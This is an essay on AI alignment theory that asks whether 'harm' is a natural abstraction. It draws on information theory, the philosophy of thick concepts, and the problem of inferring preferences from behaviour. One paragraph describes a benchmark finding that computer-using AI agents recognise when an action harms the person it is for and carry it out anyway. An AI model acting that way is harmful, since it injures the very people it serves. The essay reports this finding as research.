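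Infants, animals and people with advanced dementia cannot report being harmed, so there is no testimony from the victim and usually no police report or trial, since these depend on it. The remaining evidence is the victim's body and behaviour, and whatever the carer chooses to say. A carer who mistreats someone also has a strong reason to keep others away, so the harm leaves the fewest traces in the cases where an observer most needs them.

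Information that exists only in one person's body or memory fails the redundancy condition, just as information that exists nowhere does. So information about a perfectly concealed harm fails the condition, even though the harm may leave traces in the victim, who is worse off.

### Whether influential agents make harm natural

The traces discussed so far come mostly from the harm itself, but people also spread information about harm because they act on it. In the comments on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a reader suggested that an abstraction that isn't natural at first can become natural if sufficiently influential agents use it, since it then helps to predict distant events. Wentworth agreed, and added that this can also happen without agents. The genetic sequence shared by many similar trees can be a natural abstraction, but if the Earth were destroyed and only one tree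 survived, most of its sequence would not help predict anything elsewhere.

Harm seems well suited to this argument. After the court convicts the stranger, he goes to prison, his employer hires someone else, and the bar's insurer pays a claim and raises the premium. Parents, doctors, employers and legislators also act on their views about what is harmful. A mind that didn't care about anyone's welfare would still need to know what people count as harm to predict whom they imprison and how they spend their money.

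But these effects depend on people judging that harm occurred. If the stranger punches the man and nobody finds out, the man is hurt and no one goes to prison. If a court convicts the stranger of a punch he never threw, he goes to prison, the employer hires a replacement and the insurer raises the premium, though nobody was hurt. To predict the distant effects, a mind needs the variable "people judged this to be harm", and the argument gives it no further reason to track harm itself.

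Judgements of harm can agree even when no harm occurred. *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, by Wentworth and Lorell, points out that many books and films consistently depict the same boy, so anyone who wants to predict them needs the concept of Harry Potter, although no such boy exists. Similarly, a confession, three witnesses and a court record in a seventeenth-century village might all have agreed that a witch had cursed a neighbour. One commenter objected that Harry's repeated appearances make no sense without a real author. The village's records also had a real cause, which was the accusation rather than a curse.

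People's judgements are still useful evidence about harm. Most people convicted of assault have assaulted someone, so a mind that learns what people judge to be harm will also learn a lot about harm itself, though it will repeat people's mistakes.

It can also be hard to tell whether a change in judgements reflects a change in the concept. American law once gave landowners control over everything above their land, to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, the law was changed so that they could no longer forbid flights overhead. Another commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* took this as evidence that people reshape concepts to suit what they value, such as fast travel. Wentworth replied that people are bad at defining their natural concepts and have to correct the definitions when new situations arise. On his view, a high-flying plane perhaps never wronged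 the farmer below, and lawmakers were slow to recognise this. His reply assumes there is a fact about whether the plane wronged the farmer. The law's influence alone couldn't settle that, since the old and new rules were equally influential in their time.

The argument succeeds for some harms, because other people's judgement is part of the harm. Disgrace and ostracism hurt people only because others think badly of them, whereas arsenic is poisonous whatever anyone thinks of it. In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (2025), Wentworth argues that the shared concept of goodness consists of the messages people spread about what others should value, which often differ from what people do value. He grants in the comments that a message can become part of someone's own values once it triggers their feelings directly. Someone who has absorbed a community's idea of shame really does suffer from being exposed,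 and whoever spread the idea helped to create the harm.

### "Tree", "justice" and the gaps between concepts

The reader who raised the point about influential agents also doubted that all human concepts are equally natural. The reader argued that a concept can be recovered as a natural abstraction only if it depends mostly on the thing it describes, not on the evolutionary or cultural history of the people who use it. "Tree" is more likely to meet this condition than "justice". Game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, may give rise to some natural abstraction related to justice. But the human concept probably also depends on innate social instincts, which are complicated and could easily have evolved differently.

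Harm lies somewhere between the two. Arsenic is bad for people because of how their bodies evolved, but that is a fact about the affected party, which an observer can study as a botanist studies the evolution of oaks. The reader's doubt applies to the observer's own history. People who grew up regarding beatings as normal discipline may not count a beating as a harm, even when they can see the bruises. Harm resembles justice to the extent that what counts as harm depends on the observer's instincts and upbringing.

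Wentworth replied that needs do affect which abstractions a mind uses, since a tribe on an equatorial island may never need the concept of snow. He claimed, however, that the available abstractions are approximately *discrete*, with gaps between them, so no natural abstraction is almost but not quite the same as "tree". Two people may define snow slightly differently, but if both have the concept, they have the same one. A few examples are then enough to identify which concept a speaker means. Ten well-chosen examples would be enough to pick out one of 1,000 candidates if each example ruled out half of those left. No number of examples would identify a concept exactly if the candidates formed a continuum.

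A commenter found this unlikely, and asked why concepts shouldn't vary continuously with small changes in a system's values, training or senses. Wentworth answered with a picture of points in six clusters. Different algorithms will draw the clusters slightly differently, and a crude one may find only three, two or one, but their answers won't vary smoothly between six clusters and one. This is convincing for data that form clusters, but it is doubtful whether cases of harm do. Another commenter suggested that the social sciences, where rival schools use rival concepts, are a better model for human values than physics.

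The reader who compared trees with justice also worried that a summary may be too large for a mind to hold, so that the mind has to drop some of it, and what it drops will depend on what it values. Wentworth answered that people can refer to an abstraction without having all of its content. When people first saw under a microscope that wood consists of cells, they learned something new about trees, rather than concluding that they had been wrong to call them trees.

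Discreteness could also make the concept of harm harder to learn. In the earlier example, harm and recognised harm differ in 10% of cases. A teacher who knew every right answer could separate them with few examples, since 22 random cases would have a 90% chance of including at least one on which they differ. But a teacher who doesn't know about the concealed harms will label those cases "no harm", so every label will fit recognised harm. If natural abstractions are separated by gaps, and recognised harm is the one nearby, a few examples will lead the learner to recognised harm instead of harm.

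Harms discovered late give the learner a better clue. When doctors discovered that smoking causes lung cancer, people said that cigarettes had been harming smokers for decades. They talk the same way about frauds that auditors uncover years later. A learner that noticed this would have evidence that people use "harm" for something that can exist before anyone recognises it, even though the traces available at the time did not reveal it.

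## Whether harm summarises anything beyond a list of cases

To meet the mediation condition, harm would have to account for everything that the traces of an event have in common, and it rarely does. The X-ray and the police report from the bar both indicate that the man was hurt, but also that somebody hit him and that the blow landed on his face. Someone who knows only that a harm occurred can therefore still learn a good deal about the police report from the X-ray.

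### The smallest case

Suppose every event is either a fall or a sale, and either harms someone or doesn't. A fall may break a wrist or injure no one, and a sale may be a swindle or fair. All four combinations are equally likely, and a diary entry and a witness statement each record the combination without error.

Harm meets the redundancy condition perfectly, since either trace reveals it, but it fails the mediation condition. Someone who knows only that the event was harmful could still learn from the diary whether the witness described a fall or a sale. The traces share two bits, and harm accounts for only one of them. The natural latent is harm together with the kind of event, because either trace reveals both, and someone who knows both can learn nothing more about one trace from the other.

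Wentworth and Lorell's Theorem 1 still guarantees that harm is recoverable, because any mind whose latent mediates between the traces must have the pair, and harm can be read off the pair. But anything else that depends only on the pair can be read off it too. Four states can be sorted into groups in 15 ways, seven of which make two groups. Harm is one of those seven, and another puts harmful falls with harmless sales and harmless falls with harmful sales. This second grouping is useless as a concept, but like harm it carries one bit, can be read off either trace, and leaves one bit unexplained. Shuffling the names of the four states changes none of the probabilities, so no criterion that uses only the probabilities can favour harm over the useless grouping.

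The number of groupings grows very quickly with the number of kinds of event. Three kinds give six states and 203 groupings, and ten kinds give 20 states and about 52 trillion groupings. Real harms come in more than ten kinds. *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI* (2026) reports that there is no agreed list of harms and proposes one with more than 66 types in eleven categories. Suppose there were exactly 66 types, that each had a harmless counterpart, such as a fair sale for a swindle, and that all 132 states were equally likely. Perfect traces would then share about seven bits, and harm would account for one of them.

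A teacher could pick out harm by labelling examples, but in this model the labels don't generalise. Nothing except the label connects a harmful fall with a harmful sale, so harm would be no more than a list of cases, and a learner who knew the right label for 131 of the 132 states would still have to guess the last.

The case for harm is stronger if something else in the world depends on harm but not on the kind of event. Suppose that anyone who is harmed goes home in tears, and that a flatmate notices the tears but never hears the story. The flatmate's memory is a third trace. Of the 15 groupings, harm is now the only one that someone could work out from each of the three traces, apart from the trivial grouping that puts everything together. But no single variable both explains why the traces agree and can be worked out from each of them. Harm doesn't explain why the diary and the witness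 agree about the kind of event, and the flatmate doesn't know the kind. Eisenstat's theory of condensation would still give harm a variable of its own, because it allows a separate variable for each set of observables.

Harm could be more than a list of cases if many things respond to harm in general rather than to particular kinds of it. But these responses often track something slightly different. Prison sentences and insurance premiums depend on what people judge to be harm. Tears follow distress, so a buyer who never discovers a swindle has been harmed but doesn't cry about it.

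### Too many natural abstractions

*Take 4* of Charlie Steiner's *Alignment Hot Take Advent Calendar* (2022) raises a similar problem for human values. People who hope to use natural abstractions to tell an AI system what they want mostly worry that "human values" won't be among them. Steiner argues that having too many natural abstractions would also be a problem. People have several ways of talking about one another, each with its own concepts, and more than one of these concepts is called "human values". If any of them is natural, he thinks it just as plausible that nearly all of them are. They might even form a continuum, whereas Wentworth claims that there are gaps between natural abstractions.

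Doctors, courts and insurers use the word "harm" differently. Doctors list the harms of a treatment even when it does the patient good overall. A court usually asks whether the patient was left with an injury that someone else is responsible for, and an insurer cares about losses it can price. Each use helps predict what happens in its own setting, so each has some claim to be a natural abstraction.

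Steiner concludes that the structure of the world still provides most of what is needed to pick out the target, though not almost all of it, and that people must supply the rest by choosing examples carefully and setting high standards for what counts as a good result. One reply to the post suggests that natural abstractions would still be good enough for an AI system that carries out a limited technical task without strange side effects and then shuts down. This seems reasonable for harm. A system with a narrow task can avoid whatever the doctor, the judge or the insurer would call harm and still complete the task, but a system that runs a hospital can't, because almost every treatment has harms in the doctor's sense.

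*Reply To*, an essay answering Steiner, argues that the number of abstractions matters less than he thinks because some are more natural than others. It counts a concept as more natural the more strongly efficient learning algorithms favour it and the more simply efficient models of the world represent it. An AI system would then tend to use the most natural concept in each cluster. This ranking could well rule out the useless grouping of falls and sales, since very little else in the world depends on it.

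But the most natural concept may not be the one that people want. The essay uses "ideal values" for the part of human values that fully informed people would be happy for a powerful system to pursue. Its guess is that the most natural concept is "the minimal latents of ideal values" rather than ideal values themselves. A commenter objected that this concedes Steiner's point, because the system would learn something other than the target. The commenter seems to be right, at least about harm. When a fifth of harms left no trace, the natural latent was recognised harm, so a ranking by naturalness would put recognised harm above harm itself.

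### Shapelessness

Philosophers have debated a version of this problem for decades without using information theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that they distinguish thin evaluative concepts, such as good, bad, right and wrong, from thick ones, such as kind, tactful, selfish and cruel, which are more specific. Harm is thicker than "bad", since a bad poem need not harm anyone, but it covers far more than "cruel".

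A concept's "shape" is whatever unites all the things it applies to and nothing else. The *shapelessness thesis* holds that evaluative concepts have no shape that can be described without evaluating. Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* quotes Little's example of cruelty. A person can be cruel by kicking a dog, teasing someone who is easily hurt, or forgetting to invite a friend to a party, but a doctor who causes pain with a spinal tap is not being cruel. Little thinks that nobody can say what the cruel acts share, or why the spinal tap is different, without using the concept of cruelty.

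The thesis goes back to John McDowell's "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981), which argues against R. M. Hare and J. L. Mackie. As McDowell read them, they held that people project values onto a value-free world. On this view, someone who calls an act cruel detects some value-free feature of the act and, separately, takes a certain attitude to it. If so, every evaluative concept must correspond to a value-free classification, and an outsider who didn't share the attitude could learn that classification and use it to predict what insiders would call cruel.

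McDowell argues that such a classification need not exist, even though value depends on other facts. Two acts can't differ in cruelty unless they also differ in some value-free way, a principle known as *supervenience*. But this principle doesn't require cruel acts to resemble one another in any value-free way. However long a list of cruel acts someone compiles in value-free terms, there may be no way to continue it without understanding cruelty.

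The example of falls and sales has the same structure. Harm supervenes on the state of the event, meaning that the state determines whether there was harm, but harm is only one of 15 groupings. When each trace contains a complete description of the event, supervenience is enough to make harm perfectly redundant, so redundancy is no evidence that harmful events have anything in common besides harm.

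Jonathan Dancy put the idea of shapelessness to two uses. Väyrynen reports that Dancy treats evaluative concepts as "interest-relative", meaning that some human interest or concern gives each concept its point, and nobody can work out what the concept applies to without engaging with that concern. Dancy is also a leading defender of moral particularism, which on one common reading says that there are no true moral principles. Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, explains how particularism is connected to shapelessness. If all wrong acts had some value-free feature in common, one could state a principle linking that feature to wrongness, so anyone who thinks that such principles can't capture morality must deny that there is such a feature. Tsu notes, however, that Dancy himself doesn't think shapelessness defines his particularism. In the case of harm, a particularist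 could point out that a cut counts as a harm when a mugger makes it but may be a benefit when a surgeon does, and that no finite list of exceptions will cover every such case.

### Whether learning requires a pattern

Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, reply that there must be a pattern. They point out that moral judgements closely follow descriptive information. Someone who learns that an act broke a promise may judge it wrong, change their mind on learning that it saved a life, and change it back on learning that many more people died as a result.

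Jackson, Pettit and Smith's main argument, as Tsu sets it out, is that people can learn a word like "wrong" from only a limited number of cases, yet they go on to apply it to new ones. The best explanation is that they have picked up something the cases have in common, even if they can't say what it is. What the cases have in common may be complicated. If some games share one feature, others a second and the rest a third, then all games have at least one of the three, and Jackson, Pettit and Smith count that as a pattern. They add that if right acts had nothing in common, it would be incredible that people apply the word "right" to them so consistently.

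People's ability to recognise new kinds of harm is a good argument against the view that harm is only a list. In the example with 132 states, the learner had to guess the last label, but people rarely have to guess whether a new case is harmful. When they first heard of identity theft, they didn't need to be taught separately that it harms the victim.

Garfield, in one of several objections Tsu collects, argues that people could learn the pattern only if it were short and clear. Someone should then have written it down by now, but nobody has done so even for games. This objection now looks weak, because neural networks learn to recognise apples and no one can write down the pattern they use.

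Another objection draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, who found that people take longer to recognise that a penguin is a bird than that a robin is. This suggests that they compare new cases with typical ones, rather than checking for a feature that all birds share. Horty gives a similar account, in which knowing a concept means knowing rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly". On either account, people can learn a concept even if no feature is common to all its instances.

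These accounts may defend the shapelessness thesis against Jackson, Pettit and Smith, but they also make it less of a threat to natural abstractions. A shape has to fit every instance and nothing else, whereas Wentworth's account requires only a cluster with a well-defined centre. Harm could be shapeless in this strict sense and still be a natural abstraction, with typical cases, such as a broken leg, and doubtful ones, such as a comforting lie.

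Tsu's example of jade is more worrying. People apply the word consistently to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemical composition. They use one word for both because both are tough and polish well, which matters to carvers. A geologist with no interest in ornaments would want two concepts. If harm is like jade, a mind that didn't share human concerns might do better with separate concepts for injury, loss and disgrace.

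McDowell explains differently how people learn evaluative words without a pattern in the acts themselves. They share what he calls, after Wittgenstein, a form of life, meaning that they find the same things funny, outrageous or worth forgiving. Tsu illustrates this with an elderly man in China who dances in a colourful costume for his aged parents. Locals see filial piety, but a foreigner might watch the dance several times and notice everything the performances have in common without understanding why the term applies. The foreigner could still learn to apply it by studying the people as well as the dance. McDowell's account is therefore compatible with the modelling reading of the hypothesis, on which any mind that models humans would acquire the concept of harm, but the account is hard to reconcile with the universal reading.

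### Is shapelessness special to evaluation?

Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, finds no conclusive argument for or against shapelessness. It can be tactful, for example, to slip out of a conversation unnoticed, to stay and draw attention to oneself, or even to interrupt, if that stops someone from making a blunder. Suppose an outsider can't learn to use "tactful" from value-free descriptions alone. This may be because tactful acts share no value-free pattern, or because the pattern is very hard to detect without making the evaluations.

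An AI system trained on millions of examples might find a pattern in what a foreign culture counts as harm, even if no human visitor could detect it. If there is no pattern, the system can't find one, although it might memorise enough cases to appear to have done so.

Väyrynen accepts that evaluative concepts may well be shapeless, but doubts that this has anything to do with evaluation. "Horse" and "red" are notoriously hard to define in other terms, and "painful" is no easier. The same may be true of biologists' terms for parts of the body, since a structure can keep its role even when a gene that normally helps to build it is missing. If nobody can say what cruel acts have in common without using the word "cruel", that may simply be because few words can be defined in independent terms.

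Roberts anticipated this sort of comparison. She allows that "animal" may have no shape at some more basic level of description, but says that animals still share a value-free feature, that of being animals. Väyrynen similarly claims that all cruel acts share the feature of being cruel, and that the difficulty of defining this feature doesn't settle whether it is evaluative. If he is right, shapelessness is no special obstacle to harm being a natural abstraction. Harm could be one even if it is never defined, just as "tree" can be one even if botanists never agree on a definition.

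Väyrynen also argues that many evaluative words do have a shape once the context is fixed. An old redwood is much older than an old bumblebee, but in each context there is some age above which a thing counts as old. A selfish person might be one who prefers their own happiness to some larger amount of happiness for others, where the context determines how much larger. People can understand such a preference without asking whether it is selfish. He thinks the same may hold for "a good philosopher" once the context settles how much originality, clarity and rigour matter.

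The suggestion is harder to apply to harm. An event may affect someone's health, income, friendships and reputation at once, perhaps in opposite directions. Once somebody has decided how much each of these matters, working out whether the event was harmful may be purely descriptive, but that decision may be the evaluative part.

### Trees, money and verbs of harming

An oak is more closely related to a strawberry plant than to a pine. Trees are alike mainly in their visible form, a tall stem that holds leaves up to the light. Harms such as a broken bone, a defamatory article and a stolen bicycle have no such form in common. A broken bone is a change in a body, defamation changes what other people believe, and the theft may change only where the bicycle is and who can use it.

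Money is a closer comparison. Coins, cowrie shells and entries in a bank's computer have no common material or form either, but people accept all of them in payment because they expect others to do the same. The pattern is in how these things relate to people, and an economist can describe it without saying whether money is good or bad. Harm could likewise be more than a list of cases, since the variety of harms shows only that any pattern they share isn't in the physical events taken by themselves.

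Jebari and Greenberg (2026), in *Machine Understanding of Harms*, look for descriptive features of harm in verbs. They call words like "puncture", "crush" and "poison" *thick harm verbs* because they convey both how something happens and that it is bad. Human analysts, helped by a language model, break each verb down into the objects, properties, mechanisms and circumstances that an autonomous system would have to track. For instance, "puncture" suggests a sharp object, a surface it can pierce and something behind the surface that could leak or become infected. Jebari and Greenberg aim to build a catalogue of these features that lets machines recognise and prevent harm.

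The method suggests that particular kinds of harm have plenty of descriptive structure, which a robot in a kitchen could use. It is much weaker evidence that harm as a whole has a common structure. Punctures all involve sharp objects and pierced surfaces, but these features don't help a system recognise defamation. A catalogue built verb by verb is closer to the disjunctive pattern that Jackson, Pettit and Smith describe, in which every harm has one of many sets of features. Whoever chooses the verbs also needs the concept of harm to do so.

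The features also fail to separate harmful cases from harmless ones. Puncturing and crushing are harmless when a nurse vaccinates a child or a cook prepares garlic. The word "poison" separates harmful from harmless cases better, but only because whether something is a poison depends on who swallows it. An amount of chocolate that is a treat for a person can kill a dog. To apply the word correctly, a system has to know how the substance affects the body of whoever takes it, and that the effect is bad for them.

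This suggests that the pattern common to harms may be a relation between an event and the interests of the affected party. Suppose a landlord wants to drive out a tenant. He cuts off her heating, spreads a rumour at her workplace and throws away her post, choosing the method at random each time. Last week's method doesn't help predict the next one, but anyone who understands his aim can predict that it will be bad for her. If a landlord's acts are either all hostile or all harmless, then harm meets both conditions, because an observer can tell from any one act which sort of landlord he is, and once that is known, the acts have nothing further in common. But the observer can tell this only if it knows that the tenant needs heat in January, a good name at work and her letters. Whether the pattern is value-free therefore depends on whether an observer can learn her interests without making evaluations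 of its own.

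## How harm depends on the interests of the one harmed

A flood can ruin a farmer and benefit ducks. A sceptic can argue that harm is therefore not a feature of events, since even a complete description of the flood doesn't settle whether it was harmful. Natural abstractions summarise features of the world, so the sceptic concludes that harm can't be one.

The last step of the argument is wrong, because the farmer is as much a part of the world as the flood is, and so are the farmer's debts, appetite and plans. If the harm isn't in the event alone, an observer has to look at the affected party as well. The harder it is to find out a creature's interests, the more serious this problem is.

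### An extreme case

Suppose a faulty valve fills the tanks in a hatchery with fresh or salt water, with equal probability. Each tank holds one fish, which is equally likely to need fresh water or salt water, whatever the valve does. The water harms the fish if and only if it is the wrong kind for that fish.

Two of the four equally likely combinations of water and fish are harmful. Someone who knows only that the water is salt can't predict harm better than chance, because half of the fish in salt water need it. The same is true of someone who knows only which water the fish needs. Each fact alone gives zero bits of information about harm, but together they give one bit, which is enough to determine whether the fish is harmed.

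Once an observer has seen the water, their uncertainty about harm equals their uncertainty about the fish. An observer who identifies the fish correctly 90% of the time has 0.47 bits of uncertainty left, and one who can only guess has 1 bit. So harm can be known even though it depends on interests, provided the observer can recover those interests.

Most real cases are less extreme, because creatures of the same kind share many interests. If 95% of the fish needed fresh water, knowing the type of water alone would provide 0.71 of the one bit. Nearly everyone is worse off with a broken leg, which may be why a broken leg seems harmful in itself.

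Harm can be a natural latent in the hatchery. Suppose a keeper later notes how the fish swims and a vet examines its gills, and that both results depend only on whether the water suited the fish. Either record is then enough to tell whether the fish was harmed, and the records have nothing else in common. Harm therefore meets both conditions for a natural latent over the two records, although neither of its causes alone carries any information about it. But the records come too late to prevent the harm, so whoever chooses the water still needs to know what kind of fish it is for.

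*SEAM* (2026) tests computer-using AI agents on tasks with a similar structure. The user's instruction and each page the agent reads are harmless on their own, but together they make the action harmful to the person it is for. A fact about the person, a fact about an object and the link between them are on different pages, and no text mentions the conflict. An agent ordering lunch for a colleague would face such a task if the colleague's allergy were on one page and the ingredients on another. The control tasks keep every page the same but add a sentence in which someone states the harm, which isolates the effect of having to combine the facts. According to the paper's subtitle, agents know the harm and commit it anyway, so they may find it harder to act on the mismatch than to recognise it.

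Formal work on harm often takes the interests as given. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) describes some definitions on which a decision is harmful if it causes harm, and others on which it is harmful if the person would have been better off without it. To formalize this, the paper uses a two-valued "utility" for whether things went well, and assumes that experiments track it. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) is more permissive. It accepts any definition that makes harm a yes-or-no variable whose probability depends on which theory of the world is true. This is enough to prove bounds on risk, but it doesn't explain how a mind would come to have such a variable.

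### Relative to the affected party or to the observer

People who call harm "relative" may mean that it is relative to the affected party or to the observer. Harm is relative to the affected party if the same event can harm one creature but not another. It is relative to the observer if whether a given event harms a given creature can depend on who is judging.

In the hatchery, harm is relative only to the affected party. Salt water is bad for a carp whether the observer is a biologist or an alien. Many ordinary facts are relative in this way. A key, for example, fits one lock and not another regardless of what the locksmith thinks.

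Only relativity to the observer threatens the hypothesis directly, because it would give different minds different concepts of harm no matter how much they learned about the world. (Observers' goals may also affect which concepts they bother to form.) Suppose a fourteen-year-old boy leaves school to work on the family farm, as all the boys in his community do. Two visitors agree about what he will earn, learn and enjoy, and about what he wants, but only one thinks leaving school harms him. If they agree on all the facts, their dispute must come from a difference between the visitors themselves. They might answer that they disagree about one more fact, which is what is in the boy's interests. So even if harm depends only on the event and the interests of the one harmed, it could still be relative to the observer, because what counts as someone's interests could be.

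### Poison, food and habitat

Poison is a good example of a concept that depends on the affected party but not on the observer. Oxygen keeps people alive but is toxic to many bacteria that live in mud. Grass is food for a cow but not for a person, and the sea bed is a habitat for a crab but not for a robin. Each of these concepts describes how a substance or place relates to an organism, and biologists from any culture can test whether it applies.

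Poisons also have no common mechanism. Cyanide stops cells from using oxygen, and botulinum toxin stops nerves from signalling to muscles. Both are poisons because of their effect on a living body. A mind that had to predict which animals would sicken would find the concept of poison useful even if it had never met a human. If harm is like poison, neither its variety nor its dependence on who is harmed prevents it from being a natural abstraction.

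The comparison works best for bodily harm. Suppose a drug leaves two women infertile as a side effect. One wanted no more children and is relieved, while the other had hoped for a family. A toxicologist would find the same effect in both, but only the second has been seriously harmed. Their physiology determines what is toxic to them, but their interests seem to depend partly on what they value.

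The women's values are presumably in their brains, so those values are also facts about the world. But they are harder to learn about than toxicity. Dogs have such similar bodies that a vet who has seen chocolate poison a few of them knows to keep it away from the rest. The women have similar bodies too, but an observer who learned what one of them wants from life still wouldn't know what the other wants.

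### What interests are

Philosophers usually follow Derek Parfit in sorting theories of well-being into three families. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and lacks pain. Desire theorists hold that it goes well to the extent that people get what they want, or what they would want if well informed. Objective-list theorists hold that some things, such as health, knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

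Suppose a man's business partner steals from him for thirty years, and the man never finds out, never runs short of money and dies content. A hedonist would say the theft didn't harm him unless the money would have bought him more pleasure. A desire theorist would say it did, because he wanted an honest partner. An objective-list theorist would agree with the desire theorist if the list includes genuine friendship and the two men's friendship was a sham.

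If hedonism is true, an observer has to find out what a creature feels to tell whether it has been harmed. People share many signs of pain with other mammals, including cries, a racing heart and a refusal to use an injured limb, so pain is a good candidate for a concept that doesn't depend on humans. It is difficult to tell whether a fish or a computer program feels anything.

Desire theories require the observer to find out what each individual wants. On an objective-list theory, individual differences matter much less because interests vary little between people. The event alone may then reveal most of what the observer needs to know about the harm, as in the hatchery where 95% of the fish are alike. But the observer still has to know what is on the list. If the list depends on how members of a species live and develop, the observer could study it much as a botanist studies what oaks need.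 If only evaluative reflection can reveal it, the visitors to the farm could know everything observable about the boy and still disagree about his interests.

Hedonist, desire and objective-list theories of well-being agree about many central cases. A broken cheekbone hurts, the injured person doesn't want it, and health is on every plausible list of what is good for people. Since a natural abstraction needs only a well-defined centre, harm could be one even if philosophers never settle what well-being is. The agreement is less reassuring when someone can change what people feel or want. A drug that kept everyone content would serve every interest that a hedonist recognises, but it might do terrible harm according to the other theories.

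### Whether conduct reveals interests

An observer who can't see what people want has to infer it from what they do. In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, we can treat a person's behavior in two different weeks as two observables and ask whether the person's interests are a natural latent over them.

Stable preferences come close to satisfying the redundancy condition. Suppose a woman is equally likely to prefer quiet or company, and her choice each evening matches her preference 80% of the time. Observing one evening's choice leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty about her preference, observing a week leaves 0.14 bits, and observing four weeks leaves less than 0.002. By Theorem 1, any mind whose latent fully mediates between two of these weeks has at most 0.28 bits of uncertainty about her preference.

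The mediation condition is harder to meet. The woman's weeks resemble each other because of her preferences, but also because of her income, her habits and a bad knee. A natural latent over her conduct would have to summarise all of these. Her preferences would be one component of the summary, similar to Wentworth's comparison of values with a tree's branching pattern. They might still be recoverable from it, along with many other things, but the probabilities alone don't identify which component matters for harm.

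People's preferences also change. If there is a 10% chance that the woman's preference has reversed since last year, even unlimited observation this year leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about what she preferred then. Her present preference may be redundant over neighbouring weeks but not over her whole life.

Some changes in values are only superficial. A commenter on *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* gives the example of rats that find salt unpleasant until they are short of it and then find it rewarding. The commenter finds it more insightful to say that the rats always valued homeostasis (a stable internal state) than to say that they came to value salt. Someone replying agrees that if one set of values describes the rewards as compactly as two would, the change is only apparent. Interests described at this more general level may be much more stable than the choices they lead to.

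Preferences that adapt to circumstances are a worse problem. A girl whose village never sends girls to school may become a woman who sincerely doesn't want to read, and she may act on that preference for sixty years. Her preference is extremely redundant, but many people would say that she had an interest in learning to read and that the village harmed her. A desire theorist can reply that her interests depend on what she would want if she knew what reading was like. But she never had that desire, so none of her conduct expresses it. The natural latent would then be the adapted preference rather than the interest, just as it could be recognised harm rather than harm.

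Another commenter on the same essay describes a milder case. A child whose friends admire hard work comes to find dutiful work rewarding, but with different parents the same child might have learned to love puzzles. The adult may not be sure whether to endorse the result, and in that case there may be no answer for an observer to find.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle what people want

The calculation about the woman's evenings assumed that she usually chooses what she prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that conduct can't confirm this. They describe a person as a reward function R, which assigns a value to each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. The result is the person's policy,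 π, the complete rule for what they do in every situation:

π = p(R)

Even an observer who knows an agent's policy π perfectly can't infer its reward function R, because a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives makes every reward function fit. An assistant that doesn't know which reward function is right also has no safe option. Whatever it does, under some reward function it falls short of the best result by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

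Choosing the simplest explanation may not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an explanation, and find that some absurd explanations are about as short as any that fit. In one, the person wants nothing and just behaves as π prescribes. In another, the person wants only to do whatever π prescribes at each moment, and always succeeds. Both require little more than a description of π, which every explanation must contain in some form.

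A believable explanation is probably longer, because it also has to identify people's mistakes. For example, people offer different prices for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation would have to include details like these. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it would be longer but do not prove it. They also accept that simplicity depends on the programming language, and that someone could contrive a language in which the believable explanation is the shortest.

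The alternative explanation most troubling for the concept of harm reverses both the planner and the reward function. If the true explanation of an agent's behaviour is a planner p with a reward function R, the alternative combines −R with a planner that pursues the opposite of whatever reward function it receives. The two reversals cancel out, so the behaviour is the same and the program is only slightly longer. An observer who accepted this explanation would mistake every benefit to the agent for a harm.

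The woman who spends 80% of her evenings in quiet may prefer quiet and choose wrongly 20% of the time, or prefer company and choose wrongly 80% of the time. An observer who starts out considering both equally likely will still consider them equally likely after a lifetime of watching her. As in the hatchery case, her conduct depends on both her preference and her rationality, so the observer can't infer one from it without some knowledge of the other.

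All these explanations make the same predictions about her, so an observer who only has to predict her conduct gains no accuracy by choosing the right one. If even complete knowledge of her conduct doesn't determine a variable, that variable can't be redundant over her conduct. Her interests in the full sense, which include the fact that getting what she prefers is good for her, therefore fail the redundancy condition unless the observer has other evidence or makes further assumptions.

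An observer can still learn a lot, because both explanations include the fact that she reliably arranges quiet evenings. They differ over whether this serves her preferences. A mind could therefore have a concept of what people steer towards without assuming anything about their rationality. This concept is close to that of interests when people know what they are doing, but not in the case of a gambler who loses the family home.

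Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. They conclude that people must share normative assumptions, as they call them, about which preferences are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and that people don't get these assumptions from observation alone. An alien might not share them, but a language model could pick up many of their consequences from text in which people discuss one another's wishes and regrets. This supports the modelling reading of the hypothesis, on which minds that model humans acquire the concept, over the universal reading. The result matters most for desire theories, since someone with an objective list doesn't need to know what people prefer.

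### Reward signals as evidence

The brain may contain evidence about a person's values that their conduct doesn't. In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, an essay from September 2024, Wentworth and Lorell argue that values are structures in the mind that people have to learn about, rather than what people say they want, what they choose, or what gives them pleasure at the moment. For example, someone may be sure they want a thing, then try it and find it disappointing. In their view, people learn about their values from the brain's reward signals.

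The essay's example is a first taste of escamoles, a Mexican dish. The eater finds the taste pleasant and so values the dish more. The eater then learns that it is made of ant larvae, feels disgust, and values it less. After learning that it is healthy, the eater values it more again, this time without any reward signal, because the eater already values health. On reflection, the eater attributes the disgust to an automatic aversion to insects and partly discounts it, as a scientist discounts a reading from a faulty instrument.

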